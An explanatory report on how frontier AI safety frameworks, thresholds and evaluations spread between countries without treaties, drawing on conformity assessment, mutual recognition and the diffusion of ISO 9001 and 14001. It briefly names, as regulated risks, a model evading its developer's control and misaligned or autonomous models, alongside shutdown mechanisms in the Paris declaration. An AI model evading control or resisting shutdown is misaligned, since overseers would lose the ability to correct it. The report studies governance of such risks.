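# How frontier AI safety practices spread across borders without binding treaties

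## What are management-system standards, conformity assessment and mutual recognition?

Frontier AI safety practices are the steps that developers of the most capable AI models take to find and limit severe risks. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws set the boundary differently, often by the amount of computation used in training. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks the developer tests for (such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks), the thresholds at which it acts, and what it does then.

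Similar safety frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits have appeared in several jurisdictions, although no treaty obliges countries to require them. A developer that has satisfied one government may still have to start again with the next. Makers of ordinary goods have long had the same problem, and three instruments developed to deal with it. Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs itself. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Under mutual recognition, authorities in one country accept the test data, certificates or decisions of another. Some business groups want mutual recognition for AI too. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes it as one of the keys to a coherent system of AI standards.

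For a frontier model, five things would have to cross the border:

- a test method, meaning the tasks, the scoring and the rules for elicitation (the work of drawing out a model's best performance, by prompts, tools or further training);
- test results, meaning what a particular model did under that method;
- a risk-management process, meaning who in the company assesses risk, who signs off, and how the company checks itself;
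- a risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop;
- an incident report, the notice that a model has caused harm or that someone has got round its safeguards.

### One kettle, two markets

An electric kettle has a counterpart to each of the five, and its paperwork is easier to follow. The standard comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and national standards bodies take part in its technical committees. According to *IEC 60335-2-15:2024* (2024), a summary by the IEC's certification arm, IECEE, the current edition covers kettles of up to ten litres. It introduces limits on surface temperature, adds requirements for handle strength, and specifies salt water for the spillage test. The standard therefore contains both test methods and some thresholds, whereas in frontier AI each developer's own framework may set the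 threshold.

Who tests a product depends on where its maker wants to sell it. As adopted, the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014) leaves the assessment entirely to the manufacturer, on the ground that it knows the design and production process best. The manufacturer assesses the kettle, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and keeps the documents for ten years. The directive's procedures do not require a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to check products under EU law.

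The presumption of conformity makes this workable. If the kettle follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal), authorities must presume that it meets the safety objectives that standard covers, and other member states may not keep it out on those grounds. Under the directive, a state that later finds the kettle dangerous can still have it withdrawn or recalled, even if it complies with every rule.

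China requires certain products to be certified by an outside body before they are sold. *China Compulsory Certification (CCC)* (2023), by the Chinese certification body CQC, lists appliances for heating liquids among the household goods covered, and a companion page by CQC (2023) states that nobody may import or sell a listed product without a certificate from a designated body.

Yet the method is nearly the same. China's kettle standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 4706.19-2024* (2024), is equivalent to the IEC's 2018 text. Its drafters include testing institutes and firms that must follow it, among them the appliance makers Midea, Haier and Panasonic's Chinese company. The Chinese standard took effect on 1 August 2026, when the IEC had already moved on to its 2024 edition with the new handle requirements, so even a shared method diverges unless both sides update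 it together. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that a maker with a certificate under the old standard must obtain a new one before the next follow-up inspection, or the old one lapses.

A third arrangement, the CB scheme (for "certification bodies"), spares makers some of the repetition. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes it as a multilateral agreement among countries and certification organisations. A recognised laboratory tests the kettle once, and a national certification body issues a certificate based on the result. A member body in another country can then rely on the report and certificate to grant its own mark. IECEE (2019) advertises that makers need to do type-testing only once. In practice, countries still deviate from the IEC's text, and the certifier TÜV Rheinland notes that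 members must declare these deviations publicly. TÜV Rheinland counts 52 member bodies and about 276 laboratories in the scheme.

### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary for this comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that the IEC wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and classifies it by who does the work. In first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, and its attestation to the result is called a declaration. In second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product does the checking, such as a shop chain that audits its kettle supplier. In third-party assessment, the checking is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest, and its attestation is called certification.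 The EU's kettle rule therefore relies on first-party assessment and China's on third-party assessment, though the tests are almost the same. ISO and IEC deliberately draft standards so that a maker, a purchaser or an independent body can assess against them.

Two details of the definitions matter for AI. First, a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control is a first party, even if they belong to a separate organisation. So if a developer hires a contractor to run its evaluations (tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards) and controls the work, the results are first-party evidence. Second, ISO/IEC counts regulators that enforce product law to protect the public among the organisations that represent users, and so as second parties. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would probably also be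 a second party, although most people would call it independent.

The standard also separates testing from auditing. A test follows a set procedure to determine some characteristic of an object, such as how much water a kettle spills when tipped. An audit gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand, so an auditor has little to compare it with if a company's safety framework promises "appropriate" measures. Even a sound certificate provides only assurance; ISO/IEC notes that it gives no legal guarantee by itself, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it.

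### Standards for the organisation

An assessment can cover an organisation as well as a product. A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should make policy, assign duties, manage risk, check itself and improve. In the kettle example, an assessor could use ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, to check whether the factory controls its production and corrects its faults. The same standard applies whatever the factory makes.

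ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management-system standards into Type A, which contain requirements, and Type B, which give only guidance. A certification body (an outside organisation that audits against a standard and issues certificates) can certify only against Type A. ISO lists ISO/IEC 42001, its management-system standard for AI, as Type A.

A management-system standard does not set how good the outcome must be. The 2015 edition of ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, does not "state specific environmental performance criteria" (Danish Standards, 2015), so two factories with very different emissions can both hold the certificate. An audit of the kettle factory may likewise establish that staff log and follow up every complaint about broken handles, but it takes a product test to check whether the handle on a given kettle will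 hold. Of the five things listed above, a management-system standard is an obvious way to spread the risk-management process but a poor way to spread the threshold.

### Who vouches for the tester

Accreditation is meant to give an official in one country a reason to trust a laboratory in another. It is a formal finding by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a study for Canada's standards council, describes the usual arrangement, in which a certification body gets its accreditation from a body in its own country (in Canada, the council itself), and that accreditation body belongs to an international association.

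Until the end of 2025, two such associations existed, one for laboratories and one for certification. A single organisation replaced both on 1 January 2026 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). Its members evaluate one another and accept one another's accreditations on that basis, a principle that UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, summarises as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

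"Everywhere" overstates how widely accredited reports are accepted. The new organisation is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, with no power over any regulator. In its launch notice, it asks governments to write its arrangement into their laws. Where they don't, an accredited report may persuade a customer but not satisfy the authority. The accreditation bodies at the top of the chain evaluate each other, with no final inspector above them. This works as long as they know what competent testing looks like, as they do for kettles.

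### Four levels of recognition

ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes a mutual recognition agreement as an agreement to formally recognise the results of another country's testing, inspection, certification or accreditation. This description covers arrangements that vary widely in depth. The table sorts them by how much of the work the second country gives up, an ordering that does not come from any standard.

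| Level | What the second country accepts | What it still does itself | Example with a kettle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Method | The text of the test | Tests, certifies and decides | China adopts the IEC's 2018 text but requires its own certificate |
| 2. Test data | The laboratory's report | Judges the results, certifies and decides | A certification body grants its own mark on the basis of a foreign CB test report |
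| 3. Certificate | The finding that the kettle meets the requirements | Watches its market and acts on dangers | An EU country admits a kettle on a declaration signed in another (here the maker's own word does the work of a certificate) |
| 4. Decision | The other authority's ruling | Carries the ruling out | One EU country bans a non-compliant kettle; if nobody objects within three months, the others must restrict it too |

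Each level requires more trust than the one before, because the second country loses one more chance to catch a mistake. To share a method, it only has to think the method is sound. To accept test data, it must also believe that the laboratory was competent and honest, and that the kettle tested was the same as those sold in shops. To accept a certificate, it must also trust somebody else's judgement that the results were good enough. To accept a decision, it must also adopt another government's view of how much risk its own public should bear.

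The same steps exist for a frontier model. Two governments might run the same biology test separately, or one might read the other's scores. One might accept an outside auditor's certificate that a developer follows its own framework. At the last step, one government would allow a model onto its market because the other had. Incident reports don't fit these steps well, because a government that receives a warning can use it without recognising anyone else's assessment.

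Equivalence is a related idea, in which one jurisdiction finds that another's different rules achieve the same protection. Under the kettle directive, for example, where neither a harmonised standard nor a published IEC text exists, a member state must accept a kettle built to the national standard of the member state where it was made, provided the level of safety is equivalent to its own.

### What "without binding treaties" covers

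No treaty deals with the safety of frontier models. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no tests or thresholds for these models.

Only some of the older instruments show that countries can manage without treaties. IEC and ISO standards are voluntary until a law makes them compulsory, and both the CB scheme and the accreditation arrangement run on their members' rules. But the EU's free movement of goods is binding law under its founding treaties. Some governments also accept each other's certificates under binding bilateral agreements, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade underlies much of the trade in goods.

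### How practices spread

Recognition also requires the other country to have something to recognise. Political scientists call the spread of policies from one country to another diffusion. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define it as policy choices being "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries", sometimes through international organisations or private actors. The alternative explanation is that each government responded to its own circumstances. This is a serious possibility for AI, since governments that watched the same models improve might have written similar rules independently.

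The article distinguishes four mechanisms. Under coercion, a powerful country or institution changes a weaker one's incentives, as when the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan. Competition occurs between equals who want the same investors or customers. For example, developing countries became much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors had signed. Learning means changing beliefs based on other countries' experience. Signings of investment treaties also rose in years when the treaties were associated with more foreign investment. Under emulation, a government adopts what its peers or respected experts consider proper, without good evidence that it works. For example, many developing countries ratified international conventions on welfare rights that they could not afford to implement.

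Each mechanism requires different evidence. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify a party that wanted the policy and the channel through which it applied pressure, while learning requires some measure of success abroad and adoptions that followed it. Simmons and colleagues concede that the mechanisms are hard to separate in practice. Learning can also go wrong, as in one study in their collection, which found that rich countries heeded evidence in favour of cutting public employment and discounted evidence against it. A later work, *Policy Diffusion*, separates coercion from the other mechanisms because a stronger party enforces the adoption.

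The "Brussels effect" spans more than one category in this scheme. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through the market, without any agreement. Companies that want to sell in Europe must follow the rules there, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. A phone maker, for example, may fit the charging port that the EU requires to phones it sells on other continents. Foreign governments may later copy the rules, sometimes because those companies ask them to. The closest concept in the 2006 article is "go-it-alone power", a mild form of coercion in which a large country changes the situation for others and leaves them little choice but to follow. The Brussels effect is strongest where a company cannot easily split its product by market. A developer can hold a model back from Europe or produce a document only for European regulators,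 but it is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each jurisdiction.

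## Which frontier safety practices have already crossed borders, and how?

The published safety framework with risk thresholds has spread further than any other frontier safety practice. In two years it went from one company's policy to a pledge by companies in North America, Europe and Asia, and then into an EU code and a Californian statute. The texts make it fairly easy to trace how the wording spread, but it is harder to establish whether companies' behaviour changed with it.

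### From one company to twenty

METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

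*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the thresholds in these policies are levels of capability. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company adds safeguards, and if those look insufficient, it stops scaling up or deploying the model. Capability serves as a proxy for risk because it is easier to measure. For example, a company can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it can hardly measure how many novices will try.

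At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the central passages, in which signatories agree to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. Anthropic describes its 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The Seoul commitments are so close to this policy in structure and even phrasing that the two are unlikely to have been developed independently.

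By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The paper on China counts eight companies in default, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung.

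The twelve frameworks are more alike in their headings than in their content. METR checked them for nine elements and found that all twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Only nine contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, although thresholds are the core of what the companies signed. Cohere's framework instead covers matters such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

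### Into European and Californian law

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory whose models pose systemic risk to have a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. METR publishes clauses from the code and the law alongside clauses from the companies' frameworks, and the table compares a few phrases with the Seoul text.

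| Text | On thresholds | Who receives the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | No deployment above a "High capability threshold" until the risks "are sufficiently minimized" | The public |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | The public |
| Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 (2025) | Risk tiers that "are measurable", at least one of which the model has not yet reached | The EU's AI Office |
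| SB 53 (2025) | Thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to assess catastrophic capabilities | The public |

The legislators and drafters kept the companies' basic design, in which developers write their own thresholds and define them mainly by what a model can do.

Two changes made the text stricter than the early policies. The Code requires companies to define a tier that the model has not yet reached. When Pistillo wrote, Anthropic was still defining its highest thresholds, so a model could have become more capable than its policy covered. Under SB 53, a company can also be fined up to one million dollars per violation for breaking its own framework.

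Other elements were dropped. The Seoul signatories had promised to stop if they could not stay below their thresholds, whereas SB 53's clause on thresholds requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses them. Pistillo reports that the second draft of the Code would have required signatories to define their tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final Measure 4.1 sets three conditions for a tier, none of which requires a common scale.

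That last loss matters most to anyone who wants one country to rely on another's assessment. The companies' thresholds for biological weapons sound alike but measure different things. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. OpenAI's also covers help to novices, but compares it with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI, and Microsoft sorts models into four levels. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, and a regulator who received both frameworks would have no common unit for comparing them.

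Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with the European companies Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. All of these companies remain subject to the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU.

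### Wording and conduct

Two studies have scored companies in detail, and they measured different things.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies disclose about their conduct. It covered an earlier set of commitments, which the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. These include testing by outsiders, information sharing, the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and public reporting. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

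The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it would score the same as one that leaves them exposed. Some of the eleven companies also have few models of their own to protect. Scores can also be too high, because indicators such as whether a company "advances AI safety research" are easy to satisfy. The 53% therefore measures what outsiders can confirm. That is still the relevant figure for another country's regulator, who can't rely on conduct that nobody outside the company can see.

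Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the wording. The authors, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion a framework could get anything from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, with a median of 18%. The authors call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score does not by itself mean that a company is reckless. (SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.)

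A figure called the peer ceiling is more informative than the ranking. It is the score a company would get by taking the best clause on each criterion from any of its rivals, and it is 54%, three times the median. So the companies have only partly imitated each other's documents. The gap is widest in risk governance (who decides, who challenges the decision, who audits), where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. These clauses are the easiest to borrow because other industries have had them for decades. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, so a company has little to copy from its rivals.

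Much of the wording also leaves companies free to do as they like. They use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Several measure their risk against what competitors have already released. If one of them weakens its safeguards, the others may then do the same without breaking any promise, so weaker safeguards could spread the same way that cautious practices do.

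xAI's record illustrates the distance between text and conduct. The company committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. An earlier draft of the framework had included specific thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final version, published a month later, no longer contained them.

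### Would they have done it anyway?

Simmons and colleagues developed the four mechanisms described above to explain why governments copy each other. The mechanisms can also be applied to companies, though they fit less well.

Emulation explains the first three policies better than EU coercion or learning does. METR supplied a model of responsible behaviour, one respected company adopted it, and its closest rivals followed. Coercion cannot explain the policies because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the AI Act became law, and Google DeepMind had its own before the Code existed. The companies were not learning in the strict sense either, because nobody had yet shown that such a policy prevents harm. Fear of regulation may also have played a part. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering the same issues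 came into force. A company hoping to make a law unnecessary would have published much the same document as one preparing for a law, so the motive can't be determined from the texts.

There is a stronger case that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did. The other nine frameworks all came after the summit or in response to it, several in February 2025, the month of the deadline. No company outside the Seoul group appeared on METR's list of published frameworks. But companies that were going to write a framework anyway had little reason not to sign. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the White House commitments, where the earliest signatories tended to score highest. This could mean that the pledge worked or just that the most willing companies signed first. The eight signatories without a proper framework, and the three frameworks without capability thresholds, look like clear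 cases of emulation.

With the Code, market access becomes a factor. Mistral and IBM both signed at Seoul but had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. By signing the Code, they have undertaken to supply one to the AI Office. If both deliver, EU law will have achieved what a voluntary pledge did not, though the public may never see the frameworks. Meta published a framework but refused to sign the Code, so for Meta, at least, having a framework did not depend on accepting the EU's version of one.

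It is less clear whether California's SB 53 is an example of a practice crossing borders. Its drafters may have learned from the EU, but its clause on thresholds is at least as close to what companies headquartered in California were already publishing. For those companies, SB 53 is domestic law, and the practice did not come from abroad.

In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that parts of the EU's planned AI rules would spread through the Brussels effect, both because companies would apply them worldwide and because other governments would copy them. They expected large American technology firms to be especially likely to apply the rules worldwide. At the time, the draft AI Act focused mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than on frontier models.

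OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly bears them out. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, one document that addresses both SB 53 and the Code. It covers the four risks that the Code singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company's Preparedness Framework, in the 2025 version that METR examined, tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It did not track harmful manipulation, and the Code is the most likely reason that the new document covers it. Loss of control could have come from either jurisdiction, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

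The testing itself predates the Code. OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* presents signing the Code as reinforcing measures the company had already pioneered, and its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) traces its approach to the Preparedness Framework of 2023. The dates support OpenAI's claim that its measures came first, though the company has an interest in making compliance look like leadership. In the month the Code came out, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared its safety and security measures with existing industry practice in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, which would have been pointless if the drafters had started from scratch.

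OpenAI also says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation, that its internal practices go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic similarly published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. So EU law has probably changed what these companies write for regulators and added some risks to the list, but evidence is lacking that it changed which models they release or when. The companies can also rewrite their main policies whenever they choose. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. This Brussels effect is weaker than the one that puts the same charging port on phones everywhere, because phone makers have to change the product itself.

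### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration that commits governments and developers to work on common methods. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

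Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration first. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It also includes nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four research and civil society organisations, among them SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration remains open to new endorsements.

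The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI are also missing from the published lists. Only five of the twenty Seoul companies signed in Paris, and several of the new signatories, such as the video avatar company Synthesia, are not frontier developers in the usual sense.

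The signatories committed to setting up a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, which will build on what already exists and use common technical standards and test methods. It will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models. The signatories gave the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the AI safety institutes, a role in making methods and results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results.

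Under the second heading, accountability, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Under the third, information sharing, the parties see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information on serious ones, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

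Comparable published results would help a small country that cannot test frontier models itself, which may be part of the declaration's appeal to Bahrain or Sierra Leone. But the declaration sets no deadline for the format or the repository and does not settle who will design them. It also does not define which findings count as sensitive, so a developer could presumably withhold the results other governments would most want.

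The declaration covers four of the five things that would have to cross a border: test methods, results, risk management and incident reports. It leaves out the threshold. At Seoul, each company had at least promised to set its own threshold and to stop if it could not stay below it. The Paris text cites the Seoul commitments but contains no such promise and, as Stanciuc points out, no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The signatories do commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" may prove useful, since it would allow an authority to accept a standard that somebody else wrote, though it would not require this.

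Google did take part in the next exercise of this kind. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III called in September. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports ten principles and, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI as signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed to them. The principles call for AI that is safe, honest and under human control, and the foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

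## How did ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread, and did they change what firms did?

ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, spread to more than a hundred countries without a treaty. Firms adopted them largely because customers, many of them abroad, wanted to see a certificate. There is some evidence that firms obeyed the law more closely after certification, but it is more limited than the evidence on how the certificates spread.

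### What the standards require

To get an ISO 9001 certificate, a firm documents how it does its work, and an outside auditor checks that staff follow the documents. In the 1990s, the requirements covered areas including contract review, design, purchasing, production and inspection (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002, *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*). A certificate typically lasted three years, with regular audits in between. Certification took from nine months to more than two years and cost a firm about $187,000 on average in 1996. Research from that period usually refers to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.

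ISO launched ISO 14001 in 1996 on the same model. A facility reviews its environmental practices, sets measurable targets under a policy that senior management has approved, and puts a senior manager in charge. It also commits to obeying environmental law. However, Potoski and Prakash point out in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that a facility can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved, and that even firms with poor records may join.

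GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's annual count, lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001. The ISO 9001 certificates cover about 2.3 million sites, since one certificate can cover several. A year earlier, the count for ISO 9001 was 837,978. A change in reporting is a likelier explanation for this 76% rise than real growth of that size. ISO had already warned, in *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015), that its totals fluctuate because some certification bodies contribute one year and not the next. The survey therefore shows roughly how many certificates exist, but it is a poor guide to how fast the number is growing.

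### How customers passed the standards on

The British Standards Institution developed BS 5750 in 1979, and ISO based ISO 9000 on it in 1987. In September 1993 British firms still held 60% of the world's certificates. By then the European Community had built ISO 9000 into its conformity assessment rules for the single market, and some of its directives required firms to register their quality systems. According to Guler and colleagues, more than half of the large firms in a 1991 survey of five European countries also required certified supplies.

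ISO 9001 spreads up the supply chain, from buyer to supplier, and then into the rest of the economy. Suppose a German carmaker buys brake parts from a factory in Brazil. The carmaker can't easily watch the factory at work, so it asks for an ISO 9001 certificate. The factory gets one, and may then ask the same of the foundry that sells it metal. Auditors and consultants set up locally to serve the exporters. Rival factories see certified competitors winning orders, and eventually firms that export nothing get certified too.

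Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, identified four conditions that would have to hold if this explanation were true, and tested them using a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with part of the spread having happened this way. Firms may adopt management practices from the countries they export to.

Exports to countries with many certificates predict adoption in the exporting country, probably because many buyers in those countries know the standard and ask for it. Nobody has a worldwide count of the customers who demand certificates, so researchers use the number of certificates in a country's trading partners as a proxy for the customer pressure on its own firms to certify.

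Guler and colleagues did this for 85 countries between 1993 and 1998, which together held 98% of the world's certificates. For each country *i* they calculated a measure of what they call cohesion in trade:

cohesion of *i* = Σⱼ Cⱼ × (Tᵢⱼ / Tᵢ)²

Here Cⱼ is the number of certificates in partner country *j* in the previous year, Tᵢⱼ is the trade between countries *i* and *j*, and Tᵢ is country *i*'s total trade. Squaring the share gives extra weight to close partners. A partner with 10,000 certificates adds 2,500 to the measure if it accounts for half of a country's trade, but 100 if it accounts for a tenth.

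They also measured "role equivalence", or how closely the kinds of product a country trades match those traded by countries with many certificates. They meant this to capture competition, since two countries that both export car parts are rivals even if they never trade with each other. They then ran a count regression with controls such as income and labour force size, and with country fixed effects so that stable differences between countries could not explain the result. Because the explanatory variables are in logarithms, the coefficients can be read roughly as percentages.

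| Predictor | Coefficient | Change in certificates if the predictor rises by 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesion in trade | 0.722 | about 7% more |
| Government consumption, as a share of GDP | 0.463 | about 4.5% more |
| Stock of inward foreign investment, as a share of GDP | 0.369 | about 3.6% more |
| Role equivalence in trade | 0.146 | about 1.4% more |
| Technical publications per head | 0.017 | no clear effect |

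The results for cohesion and foreign investment are the most solid, because they held up when the researchers switched to an ordinary linear regression, while those for government consumption and role equivalence lost statistical significance. The cohesion measure adds imports to exports, so it cannot isolate the demands of foreign customers. It may also partly track a global trend, since almost every country's score must have risen as certificates multiplied around the world, although the regression includes a separate term for time. The data start six years after the first certificates, when the standard was already well established in Europe.

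Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption of ISO 14001 if a country's main export markets had themselves adopted the standard. Critics of globalisation expected trade to push environmental standards down. Prakash and Potoski (2007), in *Investing Up*, found a similar pattern for foreign investment in 98 countries from 1996 to 2002. The total amount of investment did not predict adoption, but investment from countries where ISO 14001 was common did, presumably because multinationals brought their practices with them.

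Berliner and Prakash (2013), in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, extended the work to 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. They found that pressure from export markets and foreign investors raised adoption only in countries with poor governance, measured by corruption. They argue that buyers who cannot see inside a factory judge it by its country. A clean factory therefore needs a way to stand out if its country rarely enforces environmental laws, while one in a well-governed country can rely on the reputation of its regulators. Carmakers such as General Motors, Ford and BMW required overseas suppliers to have the certificate.

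The estimated effect is small, though. In an otherwise average country with roughly the corruption score of Nigeria or Paraguay in 2009, an increase in exposure through exports from one standard deviation below the mean to one above is associated with about three more certificates. The sample median was 18 certificates, and the mean was 735.

Studies also disagree about whether ISO 14001 spread mainly through trade. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) used nine years of data from 56 countries and found that ISO 9000 spread mainly through geography and bilateral trade, whereas the environmental standards spread through geography and cultural similarity. In their main model, Berliner and Prakash found no significant effect of neighbouring countries or a shared language. The supply-chain account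 is therefore better supported for quality management than for environmental management. This makes sense, because a buyer suffers directly when a brake part fails but may never notice that the factory pollutes a river.

### Did certified firms behave differently?

All of these studies count certificates. Comparing certified firms with the rest is not enough to show whether certification changed behaviour, because firms choose whether to certify. If well-run firms are more likely both to seek a certificate and to obey the law, certified firms will look better even if the standard does nothing. This selection bias can also work in the other direction, if firms in trouble with a regulator seek certificates to repair their reputation.

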